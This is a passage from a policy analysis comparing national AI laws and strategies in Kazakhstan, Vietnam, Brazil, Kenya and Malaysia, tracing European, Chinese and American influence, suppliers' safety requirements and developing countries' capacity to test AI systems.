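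Much of this is European. Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan “On Artificial Intelligence*, a lawyers' commentary on the bill, states that the EU's AI Act partly served as its foundation. The list of banned systems supports this. The EU Act originally had eight bans, and Kazakhstan has versions of five:

- manipulating people's behaviour
- exploiting vulnerable people
- social scoring
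- sorting people by race, politics or religion from their biometric data
- reading emotions, which the EU bans only at work and in education and Kazakhstan bans wherever the person has not consented

The three missing bans cover using someone's personality to predict whether they will commit a crime, collecting facial images in bulk from the internet or cameras, and live facial recognition by police in public places. Kazakhstan also allows exceptions to its bans on social scoring and emotion reading wherever another law provides for them. Its drafters therefore adopted the European rules that bind companies but left the state considerably freer than the EU does. The government already uses police cameras, so it had its own reasons for that choice.

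A copyright clause also follows a European pattern. It lets developers train models on published works unless the rights holder has objected in machine-readable form. The EU adopted a similar opt-out in its 2019 copyright directive.

Some of the wording comes from neighboring countries. Kazakhstan defines AI as the ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results "comparable to or superior to the results of human intellectual activity". Russia's national AI strategy, as amended in 2024, has almost the same definition. Russia has little AI hardware to offer Kazakhstan, but Kazakh lawyers read Russian and the two legal systems share Soviet roots, which is enough to explain the match without any Russian offer. Simmons and Elkins found the same kind of imitation among peers in economic policy.

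Kazakhstan seems to have used European terms for its own method of classifying risk. In the EU, a system's risk level depends mainly on its use, so software that screens job applicants is normally high-risk. In Kazakhstan, the level depends on what would happen if the system broke down or stopped. The same software would probably be medium-risk there, because it could reject qualified women for years without breaking down, and if it did stop, the employer would just have to read the applications. The law refers owners to the existing rules for classifying IT systems, and the breakdown test suits a power grid or a tax database.

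Kazakhstan's rules most clearly resemble China's on content. Kazakh law makes owners of AI systems responsible for ensuring that the output is legal, and it bans systems that create or distribute illegal material. China's rules for generative AI also make providers responsible for output. But Kazakhstan already had laws on illegal content, and it would not have needed a Chinese example to apply them to chatbots.

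The mixture has left gaps in Kazakhstan's law. Khamidullina, a lawyer writing for the legal publisher Chambers, points out that it does not define an AI developer, distributor or integrator. If a Kazakh bank uses a chatbot built by a local company on an OpenAI model, it may be hard to decide who is liable when the chatbot gives a customer harmful advice. The EU Act defines most of these roles separately. Kazakhstan's law instead uses the terms "owner" and "possessor" of a system, which suit a ministry's database better than a system that depends on a chain of foreign suppliers.

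The two groupings could still affect how the law works in practice. The AI ministry decides which documents owners must keep and what counts as an AI system. When Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, it also signed the American-led AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports "pro-innovation regulation", according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. WAICO's functions include aligning members' rules. If the ministry shortened the list of required documents after a meeting in Washington, or adopted a testing guide from Shanghai, that would be better evidence of influence than either signature.

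### Seven features compared

Vietnam and Kazakhstan have AI laws, and Brazil has a detailed bill. The table compares them on seven features and lists the outside rule each most resembles.

| Feature | Kazakhstan | Vietnam | Brazil (Senate text) | Closest outside rule | Domestic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Three, by the effect of a breakdown | Three, by possible harm or confusion | Banned and high-risk uses | EU | Kazakhstan already classified IT systems |
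| Impact assessment | Yearly risk review, optional audit | Conformity check before a high-risk system enters use | Algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems | EU | Brazil's data law already provides for impact reports |
| Labelling of AI content | Machine-readable mark and visible warning | Machine-readable mark, visible label on deepfakes | Identifier in synthetic content | EU and China | Little sign of one |
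| Registration | Voluntary list of trusted systems | Notice to the ministry for medium and high risk | Public database of high-risk systems | EU for Brazil, EU and China for Vietnam | Vietnam already supervised online services closely |
| State security review | State security standards for some high-risk systems | State inspections, with defence and security systems exempt | None | China, loosely | Kazakhstan had security rules for state systems |
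| Individual rights | Explanation, objection, refusal to use AI | Notice and general information | Explanation, challenge, human review | EU | Brazil's 2018 data law covers automated decisions |
| Penalties | Left to other laws | Suspension or recall, with sanctions made public | Fines of up to R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation | EU in form, though far lower | Brazil's ceiling matches its data law |

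The EU is the closest match for most rows, but the domestic column weakens some of those matches, most clearly for Brazil's fines. The EU Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Brazil's senators used the ceiling that Brazilian companies already knew from the 2018 data protection law. That law drew substantially on the EU's data rules, so European influence may have reached the AI bill through it.

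No American rule appears in the table, because a voluntary approach leaves few distinctive clauses for another parliament to copy. Vietnam's promise that companies will not have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters when they account for a high-risk system may reflect American influence. Vietnam belongs to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that limits governments' power to demand source code. American negotiators helped write that restriction before the United States left the deal in 2017. The protection also suits Vietnam's own software companies.

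Kenya and Malaysia are harder to place in the table because neither text is an AI statute. Kenya's strategy covers infrastructure, data, research and skills, and German and EU development programmes supported its drafting. The enforceable rules are in the Data Protection Act, which Kenya's parliament passed in 2019. The Act requires many organisations that handle personal data to register, calls for impact assessments of risky processing and restricts fully automated decisions. All three provisions follow European models, although Huawei won the Konza contract in the same year.

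Malaysia's guidelines contain seven principles, which the government had already published in its 2021 AI roadmap. The first six are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft had published the same six, in the same order, in 2018. This match is some of the best textual evidence of American influence in any of the five countries, and the likely source is a company. Malaysia adopted the principles several years before Microsoft announced its $2.2 billion investment, so the investment was not the reason.

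Every country in the comparison has signed the WAICO agreement, so it is difficult to tell which of their similarities result from membership. Chile is a useful contrast because it belongs to Pax Silica and has not signed the agreement. Its 2024 bill also used risk categories similar to the EU's. Governments in both camps have therefore drawn on EU law, although the EU gave them no chips.

### How closely Vietnam followed the EU

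Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a law firm's briefing, describes many of the concepts in Vietnam's law as lifted from the EU Act. The EU Act lets the makers of films and other creative works disclose deepfakes in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". Vietnam's law, in the official translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires that such labels not "obstruct the display, performance, or enjoyment of the work". Two parliaments would be unlikely to arrive at such similar wording separately, which supports the briefing's description.

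The duties for high-risk systems also follow the EU's order closely. A provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical files and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Providers check most high-risk systems themselves, but the prime minister can list some that need an independent certificate.

Matching wording can mislead researchers about which text a government copied. Vietnam defines an AI system as machine-based software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU's definition is nearly identical, but the EU took most of it from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, including the United States. Vietnam's drafters could have copied either text, so crediting the EU with every shared phrase would overstate its influence.

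Vietnam's bans differ from the EU's in two ways, both of which give the state more discretion. Vietnam has versions of only two of the EU's eight original bans, those on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. It does not ban social scoring, emotion recognition or live facial recognition by police. It adds a ban on false content that could seriously harm national security or public order, which is closer to Chinese practice and to Vietnam's own cybersecurity law.

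The other difference is that the EU requires providers to register many high-risk systems, while Vietnam requires them to notify the science ministry of medium-risk systems as well. Medium-risk systems include those whose users might not realise they are dealing with AI, so the maker of an ordinary customer-service chatbot may have to send the ministry its risk classification before launch. China has a similar filing system for chatbots, but it also requires a security assessment. Chinese influence is a plausible explanation for Vietnam's rule, but a simpler one is that Vietnam, a one-party state with a long history of supervising websites, wanted a record of chatbots too.

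Vietnam had also begun to regulate AI before it passed this law. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, the new law replaces AI provisions in the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which the National Assembly adopted in June 2025. China proposed WAICO a month later.

### The Brussels effect

EU rules spread abroad in two ways because of the size of the European market, a process the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. A company that must meet EU rules to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to make one version of its product for everyone, so customers in Nairobi get a European safeguard even though Kenya has no such rule. Governments may also copy EU law into their own statutes. The first can encourage the second, because companies that already comply with a European rule have less reason to oppose it at home and some reason to want their competitors to bear the same cost.

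If the European Commission decides that another country protects personal data about as well as the EU does, companies can transfer data there without extra safeguards. Kenya began talks on such a decision in 2024, and the Commission proposed one for Brazil in September 2025. This is a form of conditionality in which the reward is access to data rather than aid. The AI Act offers no equivalent reward, so copying its risk levels into national law does not give a country's companies a general right to sell AI in Europe.

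Imitation explains Kazakhstan's borrowing from the EU Act better than market access, which is a weak explanation because Europe buys a great deal of the country's oil but very little of its AI. In 2025 the Act was the most complete AI law that a drafter could consult, with definitions, categories and years of published commentary, and anyone could use it for free. China and the United States had no comparable text, so the Act was the obvious template for a ministry with a few months to produce a comprehensive law.

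Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the EU AI Act would probably spread through both companies and governments, and singled out large American companies with high-risk systems as likely to spread them. A company can use the same testing process for customers in Kenya and Germany, but a government that copies the Act still needs its own inspectors, testing laboratories and technical standards, which are harder to copy than the text.

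### What the EU's delays changed

The EU's 2026 decision to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems came too late to affect the text of Kazakhstan's law. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, two days after Tokayev signed the law. Vietnam's National Assembly still passed its own AI law three weeks after the proposal.

Vietnam may now enforce European-style AI duties before the EU does. LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025) reports that AI systems already in operation have 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field, which puts the last deadline around September 2027. The EU's main duties for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2028.

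The EU's delay was partly due to late technical standards. Without them, companies could not tell, for example, how accurate a medical system had to be or what a log should contain. Vietnam's law also refers to technical standards, and the country's regulators cannot copy European ones that do not exist yet. They could write their own or adopt ISO, American or Chinese ones. The delay may therefore affect the wording of foreign laws less than the technical standards behind them, which China and the United States can also supply.

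The delay could also help opponents of bills that are still under debate. A Brazilian company can now argue that even the EU found its own high-risk rules too demanding to apply on time. The argument's contribution to any delay in Brazil would be hard to measure, because companies were already fighting the bill before the EU changed its timetable.

### Lobbying in Brazil

Brazil's AI bill began with a commission of jurists that the Senate appointed in 2022, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. The jurists knew the EU's draft AI Act well, and their text classified AI by risk in a similar way. They finished two years before China published its capacity-building plan.

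Brasil de Fato reported in late 2024 that Brazil's National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta were resisting the bill. Before the final vote, senators removed social media recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems. Conservative senators had demanded the change on free speech grounds, and it benefited the platforms. American companies probably had more influence on that clause than any American programme had on the whole bill, though the senators had their own reasons for wanting the change.

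Brazil's Senate passed the AI bill on 10 December 2024 after considering nearly 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The bill kept risk levels based on a system's effect on people's lives and fundamental rights. The Chamber of Deputies received the text in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a digital rights group, summarised the 12 public hearings that a special committee held between May and September. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until deputies and senators could agree on a text (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026).

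The Senate's text restricts the state more than Vietnam's or Kazakhstan's does. It would ban social scoring by public bodies and allow live facial recognition in public places only in listed cases. All three countries were given the same European model, and Brazil's independent courts and active privacy movement help explain why its senators kept parts of it that the other two governments left out.

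### The ASEAN guide and the African Union strategy

Regional organisations can give small governments a text they could not have written alone. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide is voluntary and bans no uses of AI. It advises companies on assigning internal responsibility, deciding how much to involve humans, running AI systems and communicating with users. Those four headings come from a framework Singapore published several years earlier.

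Both American companies and the EU tried to influence Southeast Asian governments. Reuters reported in 2023 that EU officials had visited or held talks with at least ten Asian countries to promote rules like their own, and found little enthusiasm. It also reported that ASEAN sent a draft of the guide to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. Executives welcomed its light approach, but Singapore had favoured voluntary guidance since 2019, so the companies may have been lobbying governments that already agreed with them.

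The guide was voluntary, and some members went on to pursue laws of their own. Vietnam passed a binding law less than two years later, and Malaysia's government began work on a bill. A government can endorse a regional text and still decide that its own voters, companies or police need something stronger.

African Union ministers endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It treats AI mainly as a means of development and encourages governments to apply and update existing laws and to consider new ones. It takes some of its vocabulary from UNESCO's ethics recommendation. There is much less public evidence that companies lobbied over the strategy than over the ASEAN guide. Cai and Guan approve of the strategy's priorities and argue that costly European-style compliance could restrict innovation in poor countries if it comes too early. They also warn that, although a continental strategy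 can provide shared language, it cannot make up for differences in electricity, money and staff.

Kenya's strategy came eight months after the African Union's and has similar aims. But Kenyan officials had started drafting it before the Union's ministers voted, so the timing and similar aims do not make it a product of the Union.

### Studies that code AI policies

In *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* (2023), Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime compared 31 national AI strategies. They read the texts and sorted passages into 13 functions of government, such as research, regulation and skills. They then used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to appear together, to see whether similar themes emerged without a human choosing them.

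Both methods produced three broad themes, and every strategy contained some of each. East Asian and post-Soviet countries gave most space to state-led development, EU countries to control, and the United States, Britain and Ireland to promoting private companies. The pattern fits Kazakhstan, whose law also creates a state-run AI platform and lets the government decide which sectors get priority for computing time. But imitation, shared history or similar economies could explain the pattern equally well. A strategy also shows what a government wants to discuss, which may differ from what it will enforce.

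Software that searches for copied phrases would do better at finding a source. It would work on the deepfake clause in Vietnam's law, but it would miss that Kazakhstan's risk levels work differently from the EU's despite having the same names. Translation also makes phrase matching less reliable, because two translators can turn the same sentence into different English. A good study would combine phrase matching with a lawyer's reading of what each clause does, and would include older domestic laws among the possible sources. Without those laws, Brazil's fines would look like a weak copy of the EU's, although they are copied exactly from an earlier Brazilian law.

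### What gives a government bargaining power

Cai and Guan sort countries by what they can do and by what they want from AI governance, which gives four main types:

- **Development-first** countries have limited capacity and treat AI as a tool for farming, health and education. Kenya and most other African Union members are in this group.
- **Rule-balancing** countries have more capacity and prefer flexible regional arrangements. Vietnam, Indonesia and Malaysia are examples.
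- **Sovereignty-shaping** countries have large markets or a lot of capital and try to write rules of their own, as Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia do.
- **External-embedding** countries have few specialists and depend on templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies. Most Pacific island states are in this group.

Cai and Guan classify countries by comparing several indicators of capacity with each country's policies, budgets and partnerships. Kenya ranks 68th on the index of government AI readiness they use, Vietnam 45th and Brazil 22nd. They estimate that Kenya has 19 data centres and Brazil 214. The classification involves a good deal of judgement. Vietnam fits its group awkwardly because Cai and Guan associate that group with soft law, but Vietnam has one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the developing world.

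The types are a reasonable guide to whether a government can understand a contract and draft an alternative clause. They are less useful for predicting what a supplier will concede, because suppliers also want things unrelated to AI capacity. Panama, for example, has a canal, and Kazakhstan, which Cai and Guan do not classify, has oil, uranium and a position between China, Russia and Europe. In *Kazakhstan*, Kassenova (2026) calls the country a "lightweight" by conventional measures of power but argues that these assets make it important to others.

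In August 2026, Reuters obtained an undated State Department draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Partnership, which include the United States, according to TechCentral. In the draft, the department urged governments to "choose deliberately" and said that they could not combine membership of Pax Silica with membership of "duplicative initiatives" that made conflicting demands. The draft did not mention China by name, but GDN Online, which carried the Reuters report, noted that Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groupings. Reuters could not determine when the department would send the letter or whether officials would change it first.

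This was the closest any of the five countries came to facing an open demand for exclusivity, and Kazakhstan did not give way. IntelliNews (2026) reported on 26 August that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were pushing back. In late October, RUSI still listed Kazakhstan as a member of both groupings, and work on the American-backed data centre had continued.

Kazakhstan's refusal was reasonable if it doubted the threat. Let *A* be the value to Kazakhstan of what the United States could withdraw, *C* the value of staying in WAICO and on good terms with China, and *p* the chance that the United States would carry out its threat. Kazakhstan does better by refusing if

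p × A < C

Suppose American chips and investment are worth $5 billion to Kazakhstan and its place in WAICO is worth $500 million, mostly through better relations with China. Kazakhstan should then refuse the American condition if it thinks the chance of losing the American offer is below 10%. The real values are unknown, but the formula shows how a country can depend heavily on American chips and still refuse. If the United States carried out the threat, it would also lose a supplier of minerals, and Nvidia and Firebird would lose a large customer.

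Malaysia's retreat over Huawei's Ascend chips and its permits for American ones suggest that it has less freedom in chip policy. In a trade agreement in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to make American cloud and social media companies pay into a domestic fund. The United States obtained that promise with tariffs, which apply to furniture and rubber gloves as well as technology, so even a government with capable regulators can give way because of an unrelated export.

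Brazil resisted similar pressure. In July 2025 the United States imposed a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods and opened a trade investigation that covered Brazil's digital rules. Two months later Brazil enacted an online child safety law that applies to American platforms. Brazil sells much of its output to China and has more than 200 million consumers whom technology companies do not want to lose.

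Kenya has fewer such advantages. It can play suppliers off against each other when they compete for the same project, and it attracts both sides because it is a regional technology hub. But a company that dislikes Kenya's terms can build in South Africa or Egypt instead. Cai and Guan recommend that countries include clauses against lock-in in their supplier agreements. Kenya might find it easier to win the right to move its data and models to another company than to win a better price, since a supplier confident of keeping its business would lose little by granting that right.

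## Which safety practices spread

A government with some bargaining power can ask a supplier for safer AI as well as cheaper AI. But "safe" has several meanings, and a supplier may be strict about one and ignore another. The rules and practices that people call AI safety fall into four groups:

- **Content and public order.** Limits on what AI may produce, such as filters for banned political speech and labels on deepfakes.
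- **Rights and consumers.** Protection against discrimination, ways to contest a decision, and safeguards for children.
- **Data and cyber security.** Measures that keep records private and attackers out.
- **Severe risks from advanced AI.** Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, along with reports of serious incidents and ways for people to stop a system.

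A practice can serve one of these aims and harm another. Storing every chatbot conversation makes it easier for the operator to investigate misuse, but it also gives thieves more to steal. Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

### What each supplier requires

The table sorts the main offers by their published terms. "Help" includes advice and recommendations that nobody has to follow.

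| Offer | Content and public order | Rights and consumers | Data and cyber security | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese training and regional programmes | Possible subject of policy exchanges | Help, including ethics courses | Help | Help planned, mostly on testing and early warning |
| American export packages | Absent | Privacy measures required, the rest absent | Required | Absent |
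| American chip licences | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent, though customer checks may help |
| UN resolutions of 2024 | Help with labelling | Help | Help | Help, in the American-led text only |
| UNESCO's ethics recommendation and assessments | Help | Help, the main subject | Help | Some help, mainly on human control |

None of these suppliers makes its help conditional on a test for dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department came closest in its Federal Register notice on export packages, which lists "other risk-mitigation considerations" among the national security factors. An official could use that phrase to ask whether a model helps with weapons, but an applicant would not know to expect the question.

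China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says WAICO aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but mentions no safety duty for members. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments.

The 2021 recommendation adopted by UNESCO's members is more concrete about rights. It says that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI. A UNESCO readiness assessment can show that a country has no law on these uses, but it does not test any AI system.

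Controls on severe risks reach developing countries mostly through rules and agreements that apply to developers elsewhere. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. California has its own reporting law, SB 53. The US testing centre, CAISI, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate their models before release, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A hospital in Accra that uses one of these models may benefit from the tests, but Ghana has no say in what the testers look for, and its government may see only what they publish.

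### China's safety framework

The *AI Safety Governance Framework* is China's fullest official account of AI risks. It was written by people from TC260, a Chinese committee that sets cybersecurity standards, and the national computer emergency centre, both under the country's internet regulator. The first version (TC260, 2024) called for countries to share best practices worldwide. It covered faults in the technology itself, such as bias; harms from its use, such as deepfakes; and wider effects, such as job losses.

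The second version came out in September 2025 and covers nearly thirty risks. Control of political content remains a priority, but the new version has much more on severe risks, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The drafters warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on them out of training data. They also recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" so people could stop a system in an extreme situation.

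Under China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, regulators are to grade risks by how capable a system is, what it does and how many people it affects. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a five-level scale. The framework also contains more than 30 recommendations for different stages of a system's life, such as keeping the ability to restore an earlier version. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* therefore compares the first version of the framework to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. Both versions have official English translations, so a ministry in Laos could use the second as a free checklist.

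The framework's advice is weakest on open-weight models, the products that China supplies most widely. It notes that a defect in a base model can pass into every model built on it, and that criminals can retrain an open model for harmful purposes. The only remedy it proposes is better assessment of how security flaws spread. Sunbird, which built its Ugandan language model on Alibaba's Qwen3, would learn from the framework that its model may have inherited a fault, but not how to find it.

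The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer think it is mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week. At the UN General Assembly a week later, China instead presented an initiative to help other countries adopt AI. The framework may still reach those countries through Chinese products. Chinese committees tend to turn such guidance into standards quickly, and ten days after the release TC260 was looking for organisations to draft a standard on grading risks. A Chinese company that builds its systems to that standard may well sell the same systems abroad.

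China's direct safety work with developing countries is at an earlier stage. Yao (2026) reports in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* that ministers from China and Southeast Asia agreed to promote the launch of an AI safety network, which would cover safety assessments, early warnings about models, deepfake detection and emergency response. A China-Africa plan for 2025 and 2026 also includes cooperation on AI risks and on preventing misuse.

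At a Chinese workshop in Shanghai in October 2025, 38 participants from 21 countries studied inclusive development, global governance, ethics, industrial uses and education. Dangerous capabilities were not one of the five subjects, though they may have come up under governance.

### American security terms and the criticism of risk

The American government requires cybersecurity in its export packages but criticises other governments for paying too much attention to risk. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), delivered in New Delhi in February, Kratsios attacked "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and argued that concentrating on safety and speculative risks "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy".

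In the same speech, however, he said that public trust requires frameworks to protect the public interest, and he supported American legislation to protect children, workers and intellectual property. He promised other countries that American technology would help them keep sensitive data within their borders. He also presented the absence of content controls as an advantage, promising that the technology would come "without embedded political orthodoxies".

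His claim about isolation is plausible where a rule imposes high compliance costs on small companies. But the obstacles he named for developing countries in particular were a lack of finance and technical skill. He did not mention safety policy among them, and he gave no example of a country that had lost access to AI because of it.

The American government also takes severe risks more seriously at home than in its export terms, as the suspension of Fable 5 and November's advice on AI agents showed. If the Commerce Department asked each consortium to include a summary of its models' safety tests and an address for reporting incidents, foreign buyers would get some of the same protection with little extra effort.

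### The UN consultation

In the consultation before the Geneva dialogue, only governments put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is the best-known evidence that their priorities differ. The roughly 1,500 submissions came from organisations and individuals in every region, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), and in more than 500 of them, respondents asked for the process to continue after July.

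The form, reproduced in the submission from the OECD (2026), asked respondents to select up to four of seven themes, not to rank them. A theme therefore presumably came first in a group because more members selected it, and a government could select both capacity building and safety.

If 80% of governments selected capacity building and 75% selected safety, capacity building would rank first, but at least 55% of governments would have selected both. The real shares are unknown because the ITU published no counts for each group in its announcement. It also did not separate rich governments from poor ones, so the result cannot be read as the view of the Global South.

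The themes affect the result because people who wanted protection from harm could choose different ones. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one option, while human rights and human oversight were parts of two others. A campaigner worried about police cameras might have chosen human rights, and a biologist worried about weapons might have chosen safety.

The argument for putting capacity first is that carrying out rules takes people and money. The Policy Network on AI, a group within the UN's Internet Governance Forum, made this case in its submission, PNAI (2026), which asked that developing countries get the training and finance they need to put AI governance into practice. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and the co-chairs' summary drew a similar conclusion. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally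 published* reports that the summary stressed the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI as well as access to it.

The argument for putting safety first is that some harms will happen before a country has trained inspectors, and that some rules need few inspectors to enforce. For example, a government doesn't need a laboratory to order its own police to stop using a social scoring system. In the Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), civil society groups from developing countries asked for agreed "red lines" that no use of AI should cross. Campaigners later proposed bans on biometric mass surveillance, manipulative design and AI that increases the threat from biological or nuclear weapons, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI*.

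Groups that want protection first also disagree about what it should cover. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked the Dialogue to move beyond a "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" and address harms that people in the Global South already experience. Demand for protection also comes from outside rich countries, and much of it concerns rights rather than severe risks.

The two priorities compete mainly for money and meeting time. Some training serves both, such as a course that teaches inspectors to find dangerous medical advice in a chatbot's answers. A course on using a chatbot at work serves only one. A government that asks for "capacity building" without saying which kind may get the workplace course, because that is the one companies have a commercial reason to provide.

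### Kenya and the network of safety institutes

Kenya has gone further than most developing countries in joining international work on AI testing. It was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which CAISI launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, represented it at the launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Other members sent people from institutes with their own testing staff.

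KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* lists the network's early subjects as risks from synthetic content, tests of foundation models and risk assessments for advanced AI. In late 2025 members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that members have since published shared practices for automated tests. They met again in Seoul in July 2026.

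Membership gives Kenyan officials access to methods and specialists that would be expensive to assemble at home. Kenya has also taken part in joint testing, including the exercise that covered Swahili. However, membership does not entitle Kenya to examine a company's unreleased models. CAISI has such access because it negotiated agreements with developers, most of them American.

China does not belong to the network, but it has a counterpart to a safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Kenya may therefore need a separate relationship with Chinese testers to learn about the open-weight models its developers use. India is not a member either, but it announced its own safety institute in January 2025.

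Kenya is still developing its domestic institutions, and neither its new cabinet committee on AI nor its proposed AI bill provides people who can test a model. The cabinet set up the standing committee in June 2026, and its tasks include safeguards, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The same month, EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, proposing a formal framework for AI* (2026) described the bill, which would create an independent AI commissioner and stricter duties for high-risk systems.

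Funding is also uncertain. Kenya's five-year AI strategy needs an estimated 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion), according to *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* (Njaaga, 2026). Only part of that would go to oversight. The International Science Council (2026) found that foreign grants and multinational companies provide most of Kenya's funding for AI research. A Kenyan researcher who could test an AI model may therefore be paid by the company that supplies it.

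There seems to be no public record of a Kenyan government body independently testing a leading model for dangerous capabilities. Most developing countries have fewer resources for such testing than Kenya. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) notes that many states have no infrastructure for safety testing. It proposes a common UN framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with shared risk categories and minimum disclosure. But the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so such a framework would depend on voluntary contributions.

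### What a small team can test

A small country does not need to repeat every test that Britain or the United States performs. Checking whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires specialists, secure facilities and often a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Britain gave the taskforce that became its safety institute an initial £100 million. But nurses with a good set of questions and some time can check whether a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in Swahili.

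The number of questions depends on how rare a fault the testers want to find. If the model fails on a share *p* of questions, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a model that gives dangerous advice once in 200 answers, *n* is about 600. At five minutes an answer, nurses could check all 600 in 50 hours. The questions have to resemble those that patients ask, and the nurses have to recognise a bad answer. The team should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

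Universities could do some of this work. The Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology says it joined the UN-supported capacity-building network as a founding member in July 2026. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary also wanted independent evaluators outside the official safety institutes. A university laboratory with health workers and native speakers could contribute tests that an institute in London would struggle to write.

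### Why a rule without a test may change little

Suppose a law requires the provider of a high-risk system to find and fix dangerous faults, and the provider sends the regulator a document saying it has done so. If the regulator cannot test the system, it has to accept the document or reject it without evidence. Over time, providers learn that a well-written document is enough to satisfy the regulator.

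A company that cares only about money will fix a fault if the repair costs less than the fine it expects. Let *k* be the cost of the repair, *q* the chance that the regulator inspects the system, *d* the chance that an inspection finds the fault, and *F* the fine. The company makes the repair if

k < q × d × F

The maximum fine in Brazil's AI bill is about $9 million. Suppose a repair costs $400,000, the regulator inspects one system in 20, and an inspection finds the fault half the time. The expected fine is $225,000, so the company leaves the fault alone. If the regulator inspects one system in five, the expected fine rises to $900,000 and the repair becomes worthwhile. If the regulator has no ability to test systems, its inspections will almost never find the fault, and even a very large fine will have little effect.

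Companies also worry about their reputation and their customers, and a law can help people claim compensation after an accident. Some rules need little testing, such as a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Testing capacity matters most for hidden faults, such as a loan system that discriminates or a model that explains how to make a weapon.

A government could also rely partly on other people's tests, such as a developer's evaluation reports or results from a trusted institute abroad. It would still need someone who can tell whether those results apply to its language and to the version of the system it is buying.

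### Does competition lower requirements?

Many people fear that rivalry between suppliers will reduce safety, and the EU's representative warned in Geneva of a race to the bottom. An American company might require a ministry to pay for an independent test when a Chinese competitor does not. If the test costs the ministry more than it would gain by choosing the American product over the Chinese one, the American company has to drop the requirement to win the sale. A supplier with a much better product can keep the requirement and still win.

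The United States has that advantage in advanced chips, and competition with China has made its security conditions on them stricter. Competition has not similarly tightened conditions on discrimination or dangerous capabilities, where they would do little to exclude a rival.

Some developments do fit the fear. Yao and colleagues observe that national AI policies have put less emphasis on security since 2025, that Britain and the United States renamed their safety institutes, and that the international summits turned towards innovation and investment. The United States also dropped its plan to give countries more chips in return for commitments on AI. But an American president who opposed much AI regulation at home took office during the same period, and that could explain many of these changes even without competition for customers in Africa or Asia.

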